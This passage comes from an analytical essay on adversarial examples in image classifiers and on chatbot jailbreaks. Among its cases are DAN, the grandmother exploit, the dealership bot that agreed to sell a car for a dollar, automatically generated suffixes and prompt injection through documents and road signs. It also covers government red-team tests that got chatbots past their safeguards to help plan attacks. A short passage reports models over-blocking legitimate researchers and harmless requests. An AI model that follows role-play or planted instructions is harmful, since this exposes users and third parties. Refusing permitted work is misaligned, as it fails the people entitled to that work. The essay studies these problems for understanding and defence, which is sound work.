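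His main objection was that networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. He illustrated it with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers they had not seen but failed on all the odd ones, which a person who had seen the same examples would simply copy. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110), because every even number ends in 0 and training had never rewarded the network for producing a final 1.

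Marcus argued that the networks of 2018 still had this problem, and that their "vulnerability to fooling" could be seen as an extension of it. The problem was his main reason for thinking that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems, would need techniques besides deep learning. He described deep learning as one tool among many and did not want to abandon it.

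The panda fits this diagnosis less well than the odd numbers do, because the altered panda differs from an ordinary photograph by less than one brightness level, whereas an odd number is obviously different from all the training examples. Marcus had clearer evidence from other fields, where anyone can see what changed and why it should not matter. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. A program that had learned the video game Breakout failed after small changes such as a shift in the paddle's height.

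The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the argument about understanding most directly, in a New York Times essay of November 2018, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019). She began with ordinary errors. Her phone had transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed". A translation program had mistaken a pig's pen for a writing pen. Vision programs had misclassified the furniture and other objects in a living room after researchers pasted in a small picture of an elephant. She then turned to adversarial examples, which she called "even more worrisome". She attributed both kinds of failure to a lack of understanding, so her argument would hold even if adversarial examples had a more innocent explanation.

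She described two of the experiments inaccurately. She said that stickers could make a self-driving car's vision system read a stop sign as a yield sign, and that altered audio could give Siri or Alexa a hidden command. The sticker team had tried to make its own classifier read the stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the audio attack she cited had worked only on sound files fed to DeepSpeech. These errors weaken her warning about products. They don't weaken her claim about understanding, because a research network is as good a test of that claim as a commercial one.

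Both critics repeated the point elsewhere. When a study found that AI systems failed a vision test a child could pass, Marcus told Quanta Magazine (2018) that it was a reminder that "'deep learning' isn't really that deep". In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) wrote that even the most advanced systems still lacked a human-like understanding of the concepts people tried to teach them.

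### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of the surface patterns a network matches are real regularities in the data, whereas critics who point to these patterns usually imply that they are accidents. Andrew Ilyas and his co-author Logan Engstrom had helped to make the turtle.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. Take a classifier with two labels, and write $y = 1$ for "panda" and $y = -1$ for "gibbon". After scaling $f$ to have an average of zero and a variance of one, they call it useful if it tends to agree with the label:

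$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

If, for example, the shape of the ears has a usefulness of 0.5 and small changes to the pixels can shift that feature by at most 0.1, it still scores 0.4 under attack. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.8, but if tiny changes across thousands of pixels can shift it by 2, its score under attack falls to -1.2 and it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network tends to use the texture anyway. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other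 equally predictive feature.

Their most surprising experiment tested whether such fragile features help with ordinary pictures. They gave each training photograph a new label at random, then perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it that label. To a person, the collection looked mislabelled. An obvious picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled as a cat. They then trained a new network on this collection, and it classified ordinary, unaltered photographs with good accuracy when tested against their true labels.

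The second network had learned to recognise real cats from perturbed pictures of other things. What it learned worked on unaltered photographs, so the perturbations must have carried something that real cats have in common. This holds even if the second network was copying the first, whose answers had determined the perturbations.

Another experiment used a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network with adversarial training. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better than usual. A network trained the same way on a set built from a standard network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from the pictures a network learns from, and not only from the training method.

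This explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that do not use these fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the fragile features may also be less strange than they look. Some respond to small patterns that, on their own, mean nothing to a person but occur alongside familiar ones, and others respond to quirks of the dataset.

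A classifier vulnerable to attack may still have learned something true about cats. A sceptic can accept this and reply that the classifier has not learned what people mean by "cat". The experiment supports that reply, because the second network learned from pictures in which no person could see a cat.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned whether a pattern has to be either real or noise. He proposed that some of the features behind adversarial examples may be artefacts, which arise from the way an instrument processes its input. The changing pitch of a passing train's horn is an example. A listener who doesn't know the cause may think the horn itself changes its note, while one who does can use the change to work out the train's speed. Because such features predict well but can be misread, Buckner wanted a theory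 of where they come from before scientists rely on them or discard them.

The riddle in the title of Buckner's paper comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue", meaning green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and it is hard to say why people should trust only the first. Buckner asked a similar question about the features in adversarial examples, which was whether people would use them too if they could see them. People ignore these features partly because their eyes cannot detect them, but the features may still be useful. A network that predicts how a protein folds may owe its success to patterns that no biologist can follow. If so, the use of patterns people can't see is a weak objection to a network in science, though it is still a good objection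 to one that has to read road signs the way drivers do.

### Experiments on people

The first premise holds only if people, who do understand what a panda is, would not be affected by the alterations. Goodfellow had argued that if human brains made the same mistakes as machines, adversarial examples would work on us as optical illusions. Three groups of experiments tested whether they do.

The earliest study was *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Elsayed, Shankar, Goodfellow and colleagues. In the published version, 38 people chose between two labels for pictures shown for 63 or 71 milliseconds and followed by flashes of black and white noise. The researchers blurred the input as the human eye does before computing the perturbations, which changed colour values by 32 levels out of 255. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down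 before adding it, which kept the amount of noise the same but meant it no longer matched the picture. Most people made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up.

The noise might only have hidden the animal, so Elsayed and colleagues added a test with no correct answer. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the perturbation aimed at more than half the time, which is good evidence that the perturbations carry some meaning for people. However, the researchers reported in their preprint that when people had longer to look, the true answer stayed obvious in most cases, although one picture of a cat altered towards "dog" still had a strong effect. They narrowed the claim in the title from fooling "Human" vision in the preprint to fooling "Time-Limited Humans" in the published paper.

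In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph, perturbed towards different labels. Both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The question was sometimes which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

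With changes of 2 levels, people agreed with the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had played no part in making the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. Suppose that whoever is unaffected by the perturbation on a given trial guesses at random. If the perturbation decides a share $q$ of the trials, the rate of agreement is

$$q + \frac{1 - q}{2} = \frac{1 + q}{2}$$

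which gives $q = 0.04$ for people and about 0.71 for the network. The effect on people is real but tiny, and it appeared only because the question gave them nothing else to go on. When they had to name single pictures, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. In a summary for Google DeepMind, Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, chose a suitably modest verb.

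Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They list several reasons why networks react much more strongly: a network learns from still pictures, usually for a single task, has little explicit representation of three-dimensional objects, and mostly passes signals in one direction, whereas the brain has many feedback connections. They cite studies in which networks became more robust after training on more pictures or on several tasks at once, or after researchers added feedback connections or some representation of depth and separate objects. If that is right, part of the weakness comes from how researchers built and trained the classifiers of the 2010s, and is not essential to deep learning.

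Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess the wrong label a machine gave a picture. They ran eight experiments online with 1,800 people. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as bagels and pinwheels. Others were altered photographs and computer renderings of objects from the turtle's makers. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people matched the machine on average.

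| Pictures and choice | People who beat chance | Average agreement with the machine | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine digits to choose from | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
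| Rendered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ widely in the second row. With 48 labels, anyone who chose the same label as the machine for at least two of the 48 pictures counted as beating chance, but nobody did so for as many as half of them. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded people would have met that two-picture threshold.

They also suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or shape. The network had labelled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, a "volcano". They offered people four labels that all suited such a curve: volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across ten pictures with labels chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the wrong labels were picked at random, agreement was 49.8%. The network had been more than 99% confident when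 choosing among all 1,000 of its labels.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that people and networks see these pictures alike. Zhou and Firestone's point about what a classifier's answer means holds up better. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a classifier can't make this distinction and must always pick the nearest label. When it calls an orange blob a bagel, the answer may reflect the few labels available more than what the classifier perceives. The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* is more cautious than the preprint. It says only that this challenge to the similarity of people and machines may not be as simple as it appears, and that there may be other reasons to doubt the similarity.

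Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda image. They considered it a weak test of how people recognise objects, because the change is too faint for the eye to see, or even for a screen to display.

The experiments refute the first premise in its strictest form, since an altered image can nudge people who know what an omelette is very slightly towards "cat". But people who had time to look usually kept the right answer, even when the same kind of change made a classifier switch. This fits well with a weaker premise, that understanding usually protects a person from changing the answer.

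### Understanding, reliability and general intelligence

Marcus and Mitchell used the same few experiments in support of three conclusions, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim that the classifiers lack understanding holds up if "understanding" means having roughly the concepts people have, because the classifiers' categories depend on details that people neither see nor care about. The claim is weaker if the word means having learned something true about the world, given the network that learned to recognise cats from pictures of other things. Robustness would not settle the matter either, since a barcode scanner is hard to confuse but does not understand what it scans.

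The examples show that an attacker with enough knowledge can cause a network to make errors. They are weak evidence of how often a network fails when nobody is attacking it, because such inputs almost never occur by chance. Mitchell's other cases, such as unusual lighting and the pasted elephant, are better evidence of everyday unreliability, and a test on the actual product would be better still.

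Later evidence has counted most against the third conclusion, that deep learning would not lead to general intelligence without help from other methods. Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. Chatbots built on deep networks now answer such questions easily. He also hoped that AI would one day make its greatest contributions in fields like automated scientific discovery, and feared that researchers would miss the chance by focusing on too narrow a class of models. In 2026, systems built on deep networks solved famous open problems in mathematics and produced new results in science.

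Those systems are far larger than the classifier that mislabelled the panda. They work on a problem in many steps instead of naming a picture in one pass, and they often use other software, including proof checkers. A defender of Marcus could call this deep learning supplemented by other techniques, which is what he recommended. That is partly fair, but a proof checker can only reject a bad proof, and the network still has to find a good one. It is hard to explain how a network that merely fills the gaps between its training examples could have found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

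Mitchell was "certain" that forecasts of human-level AI, including one for the mid-2020s, would fall short. Whether the mid-2020s forecast did depends on what counts as human level. She also thought progress towards understanding would probably require a step back from "ever bigger networks and more massive data collections". Much of AI's progress since then has come from bigger networks and more data, along with better training methods. Her claim was about more than results, so she could still answer that none of this amounts to human-like understanding.

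Deep learning models have succeeded in mathematics, but slight alterations to an image can still make leading models describe the wrong picture, as the 2026 experiments on commercial chatbots showed. A model can evidently be very capable at one kind of task and easy to fool at another, so a mislabelled panda was not good evidence about what deep learning could eventually achieve.

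## Chatbot jailbreaks as the new public demonstrations

When Marcus and Mitchell drew lessons from the fooled classifiers, few of their readers could have repeated the experiments. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use in a browser, and people soon began sharing screenshots of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vice explained the term by comparing it to unlocking an iPhone to run apps that Apple has not approved. Within a year, such screenshots seem to have replaced the panda as the usual illustration of AI going wrong, though nobody appears to have counted the stories that used each.

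### DAN and the grandmother

The first famous jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Reddit users created it in December 2022, according to Neowin. They told ChatGPT to play a different chatbot that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Vice reported that people had got it to produce curse words, slurs and conspiracy theories. By 10 February 2023, DAN was well known enough for Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) to explain it as an internet joke, with comparisons to Gollum and Mr Hyde.

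Much of the coverage was light-hearted. Kotaku Australia (2023) compared the episode to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016, but its writer ended the article by saying they were off to play with DAN. The article also reported that asking ChatGPT to break its rules sometimes seemed to be enough. Fortune (2023) reported that the people writing jailbreaks included anonymous Reddit users, technology workers and university professors. One of its examples was a chatbot that explained how to pick a lock, information that is already easy to find.

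The "grandmother" story followed in April 2023. Users of Clyde, an OpenAI-powered chatbot on the messaging service Discord, put forbidden requests inside a sentimental story about a grandmother. OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) records that Clyde gave out instructions for making napalm, methamphetamine and malware. A screenshot of such a reply proves that the chatbot failed to refuse, but not that the instructions would work.

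### The car for a dollar

In December 2023, Chris Bakke got the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. The post about it drew more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One. Other visitors got the chatbot to write computer code or recommend a Ford. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), the head of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, learned of the problem from an alert.

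The Autopian tried the chatbot about a day after the posts appeared and found it largely locked down, so its reporters could not confirm what the screenshots showed. The dealer removed the chatbot, and nobody appears to have bought a Tahoe for a dollar. General Motors responded that the episode was a reminder of the importance of human intelligence, and reporters who tried the same trick on Ford dealers' chatbots failed, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*.

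In this case the chatbot made a promise on behalf of a business that had never authorised it to negotiate, rather than saying something dangerous, as with DAN. Most people can judge that mistake without technical knowledge, which probably explains the 20 million views.

### Suffixes made by a search program

The jailbreak most similar to the panda example appeared in July 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a program to generate long suffixes that looked like gibberish. Chatbots that refused a harmful request often complied when it ended with one of these suffixes.

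The attack borrowed its gradient-guided search from the work on images. The researchers used open models, whose weights anyone can download, to compute which changes to the text would make a model more likely to comply. This was clumsier than altering the panda image, because a program can adjust a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount but has to replace a word outright. The program could use the gradient only to pick out promising replacements, which it then had to test.

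Like earlier adversarial examples, the suffixes also transferred between models. The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) reported that the researchers were surprised when suffixes made on open models worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers' paper gives success rates of 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

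Role-play jailbreaks such as DAN work differently from the panda attack. The people who wrote DAN typed requests in plain English, read the replies and tried again, without access to the model's weights, computing gradients or training a substitute model. The panda attack relies on details that people cannot see, while role-play relies on the chatbot's ability to follow a story and stay in character, which its developer wanted it to have. Making a model less sensitive to tiny changes in its input would therefore do little against DAN. The same story often worked on several chatbots, probably because companies trained them on similar text to be similarly obliging.

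News coverage made the suffixes sound easier to use than they were. The Times story, as Deccan Herald reprinted it, said the researchers had shown how "anyone" could get nearly unlimited harmful information from any of the leading chatbots. Anyone could paste a published suffix, but making a new one took programming skill and computing power, and the attack's success rate on Claude 2 does not fit the claim about every leading chatbot. TechRadar's headline said researchers had proved that ChatGPT and other big bots could, and would, "go to the dark side". Somesh Jha, a security specialist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, called the paper "a game changer" that might force the industry to rethink its safeguards. His warning was more useful, because a company can easily block one suffix but the program can then search for another.

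### The cases of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Cisco, a maker of network equipment, reported that DeepSeek R1, a new model from a Chinese company, had refused none of 50 harmful requests. The result was widely repeated because R1 was the most talked-about model of the month. In July 2026 Cisco tested 15 models with conversations of up to five turns about biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that no model resisted fully and that attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. The same article mentions that Claude had made the opposite error by blocking legitimate researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

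In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British security company, had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images by slightly changing a widely known prompt, without asking for such images. OpenAI added safeguards, but Mindgard said it soon found ways around those too, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). Retellings introduced small errors, as they had with the turtle. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) called the model, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's latest, although it was the previous one, as InternetUA correctly reported.

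The jailbreak with the largest consequences was far less vivid. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, started the events that led to the order.

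Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every other model the company tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but outsiders can repeat the comparison.

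The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests and replies. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

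During the same weeks, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny posted that he had broken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it had found no sign that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to obtain dangerous material. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguished talking a model out of a refusal from defeating the separate classifier behind it, a difference that most readers of a screenshot would miss.

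### Jailbreaks and images compared

| Demonstration | Who could repeat it? | Did a product fail? | Does the input look odd to a person? | Reported harm | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Someone with the network's weights | No | No | None | No product to patch |
| Stickered stop sign | Someone with the classifier's weights and a printer | No | Like vandalism | None | No product to patch |
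| DAN and the grandmother | Anyone with an account | Yes | Strange, but readable | Offensive text and dangerous instructions | Patches, followed by new versions of the trick |
| Car for a dollar | Any visitor to the site | Yes | No | Embarrassment | Mostly locked down in about a day, then removed |
| Zou's suffixes | Anyone, once published; making one took skill | Yes, at very different rates | Yes, gibberish | None | Easy to block one suffix, hard to block the method |
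| Fable 5 bypass | Amazon's researchers; the full method was not public | Yes | No | No attack, but more than two weeks without the models | New classifier in under three weeks |

Jailbreaks are better evidence than the images on the point that the press most often got wrong in 2017, because the system that fails is one that people use. Sceptical readers can also try one themselves. But a jailbreak may stop working overnight, whereas anyone can still download GoogLeNet and test the panda attack on the same network. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, and people post the replies that amuse or alarm them, so one screenshot is weak evidence of how often a model fails.

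Low failure rates are less reassuring for a chatbot than for a car's sign reader, because a chatbot user can keep trying, while someone who sticks a pattern on a road sign has to hope it works when a car passes. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the lowest rate in Cisco's test, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. Companies can make this harder by watching for repeated attempts and suspending accounts.

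Jailbreaks also involve a different kind of error. GoogLeNet's label for the panda photograph was wrong regardless of what its developers thought, whereas a jailbreak counts as an error because it breaks rules that the chatbot's developer chose. As a safety margin, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Getting such a request through is technically a jailbreak, even if the answer could not hurt anyone.

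### Instructions hidden in documents and on signs

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, someone else plants text in a document, web page or other material that the model will read, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction, so the user may be the victim. For example, an assistant that summarises emails might follow an instruction in one of them and forward private messages.

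Official sources have blurred the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". The OECD entry classifies the grandmother story as prompt injection. According to Biometric Update, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, used the same term in 2024 for a user who rewords a forbidden question as a request for a story. The difference matters for defence because suspending an abusive user does not protect a chatbot from a poisoned web page.

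Prompt injection has also been demonstrated with road signs. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues showed, in simulation and with a small robotic car, that signs with printed instructions could misdirect drones and driving systems controlled by models that read both pictures and text. Unlike the classifier that misread a sign because of stickers in 2017, these models read the signs correctly and followed the instructions, so better reading alone would not help.

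### Governments test the safeguards

Policy documents had mostly retold other people's experiments with images, but public bodies began to run their own experiments with jailbreaks. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Since its interim edition that year, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has cited jailbreaks as a reason not to rely on a model's training alone.

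Companies also gave the testers far better access to their systems than the makers of the stop-sign stickers had to a car. CyberScoop reported that, between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance, and models with their guardrails removed. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models and classifiers. In December 2025 the British institute wrote that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological requests in one model, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

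Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking it. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The US government still acted on a narrow jailbreak days later. Anthropic complained that the same standard would halt all new releases by leading developers, since perfect resistance was probably impossible.

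In November 2026, GAO published its own tests in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026). Investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. Two of the platforms gave information about making and setting off a bomb, and the other two about attacking the electrical grid. The prompts triggered safeguards every time, including account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

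GAO also wrote that the information "wasn't new", but argued that the platforms assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. That would be a real advantage for an attacker, but measuring it would require timing a similar team that had only a search engine. The auditors promoted the work with a 12-minute video. The headline of Gliha and Freeman (2026), *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, mentioned neither the bypassing of safeguards nor the fact that the information already existed.

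### Shallow training or harmless embarrassment?

Many researchers think that jailbreaks reveal how little safety training changes a model. Training teaches the model to refuse, but the knowledge it refuses to share stays in its weights, and a change of wording can bring it out. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Role-play, gibberish and ordinary conversation have all worked as jailbreaks on models from many companies, which also supports this view.

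Others see jailbreaks as mostly embarrassing. DAN swore, the dealer's chatbot made a promise that nobody kept, and other models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. Some of DAN's creators told Business Insider in 2023 that the argument over guardrails might soon be obsolete, because open models would come without restrictions. People also don't always need a jailbreak. In late 2025 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violence, and eight of ten popular chatbots gave them practical help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). The public learns little about this kind of failure from viral jailbreaks, though it may matter more.

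The two readings are compatible, because safety training can be shallow even if most of what it hides is harmless. The evidence that it is shallow is strong for models that rely on training alone, but weaker for products that also have separate classifiers. This is why the hours the British testers needed to find a jailbreak are a better measure of safeguards than a screenshot of a successful one.

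A draft scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 dispute is meant to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. It applies only to cybersecurity and has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated at the lowest level, however famous it is. Anthropic has a stake in how the scale is defined, since the bypass that took its models offline would, by the company's own account, score low.

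The scale shows why the same trick can become more or less dangerous over time. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have scored high, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. A trick can become more dangerous when a new model has abilities that no public tool can match. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few partners.

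## What real attacks and accidents show about the famous examples

Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to the tools an attacker already has. In 2018 Justin Gilmer, who had helped to make the toaster patch, raised a similar question about how much adversarial examples help attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which he wrote with Goodfellow and three others, argued that most research on defences made assumptions about attackers that had little connection to any real security problem.

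### What an attacker is free to change

Researchers who designed defences usually assumed that the attacker started with a randomly chosen picture and could change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked at real and plausible attacks and found much looser limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or with a film of a television screen. A spammer has to get an advertisement across but can build the image from scratch. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues also searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need an invisible change, and found no compelling case.

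Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, from any angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with a missing sign even if nobody attacks it. Serban and colleagues acknowledged that removing the sign is easier than perturbing it, and concluded that tiny perturbations matter more for robustness than for security.

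The table applies Gilmer's questions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and freedom of action to four of the demonstrations. Gilmer and colleagues did not discuss the turtle, so its row extends their argument.

| Demonstration | What would an attacker want? | What did the researchers know? | What did they change? | Is there an easier way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Any wrong label; no practical purpose given | The network's weights | Every input number, very slightly | Submit a picture the network already gets wrong |
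| Stickered stop sign | A car that fails to stop | The classifier's weights | Parts of the sign, visibly | Cover the sign or knock it over |
| Turtle | A false alarm about a weapon | The network's weights | The colours of the surface | Carry a toy gun |
| Eyeglass frames | To pass as someone else, or to avoid recognition | The network's weights, in most tests | The pattern on the frames | Wear a disguise that also fools a guard |

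The glasses come closest to a realistic attack. Gilmer and colleagues thought that people banned from a building might well try to get past its face-recognition cameras without looking odd to the guards. But they expected an attacker impersonating a particular person at a checkpoint to choose a good prosthetic disguise rather than the glasses, because a guard could compare the visitor's face with the photograph the software had matched.

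An attacker who can choose the picture may not have to alter it. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, had fun finding photographs it got wrong, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The best-defended classifier for small colour photographs in the RobustBench ranking labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly. If its errors are independent, someone who submits 20 different pictures has a 73% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.936²⁰). A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier.

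### Two replies

Goodfellow disagreed with part of the paper he had co-written. He argued that how easily an attacker can find an input the model gets wrong matters more than how many such inputs exist. The method used to make the panda example directly finds an error that random searching would almost never find. He also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research into how networks work.

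According to Gilmer and colleagues, the panda paper used small perturbations as an easily scored toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones. When they wrote, that had not happened. Gilmer's team attacked the strongest defence for handwritten digits by changing only the background, which left every digit readable, and the defence failed every time. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and with no access to the model. The small-perturbation test is a clean experiment, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a defence will withstand other attacks.

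The other reply is that attacks improve. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of the nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Doubts about moving cameras also faded quickly once the turtle's makers had a method that allowed for many views. This history is a good reason not to assume that an attack that fails today will keep failing. It doesn't answer the objection about the bag, since an attacker with a better sticker could still use a bag instead.

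A sticker might work better than covering the sign if the attacker needed time. Drivers will soon report a covered sign but may ignore what looks like graffiti, and Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. The most convincing case since 2018 of an attack that needs to be hard to notice is probably the altered photographs that led chatbots to call the Moon landing fake. The person asking the question also sees the picture, so the change has to escape notice, but it doesn't have to be impossible to see.

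### A Jeep in the desert

RAND tested the threat for the US Defense Department in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues introduced the subject with the turtle, then asked whether an enemy could hide a valuable vehicle from software that searches camera footage, radar images and intercepted radio traffic.

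The researchers began with the method used to create the panda example and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Their simple classifier labelled 73% of the unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it five times, each under a different assumption about what the attacker knew about it. An attacker without the classifier's weights had to train a substitute and rely on the attack also working on the original.

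| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing at random would give 10%. Keeping everything secret therefore saved the defender only ten percentage points out of 65, which is weak support for RAND's advice to protect training data and model details. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target because the pictures were so alike. All five attackers could also change the pixels directly. To do that to a military system, an enemy would first have to break into its network, and could then do more harm in other ways.

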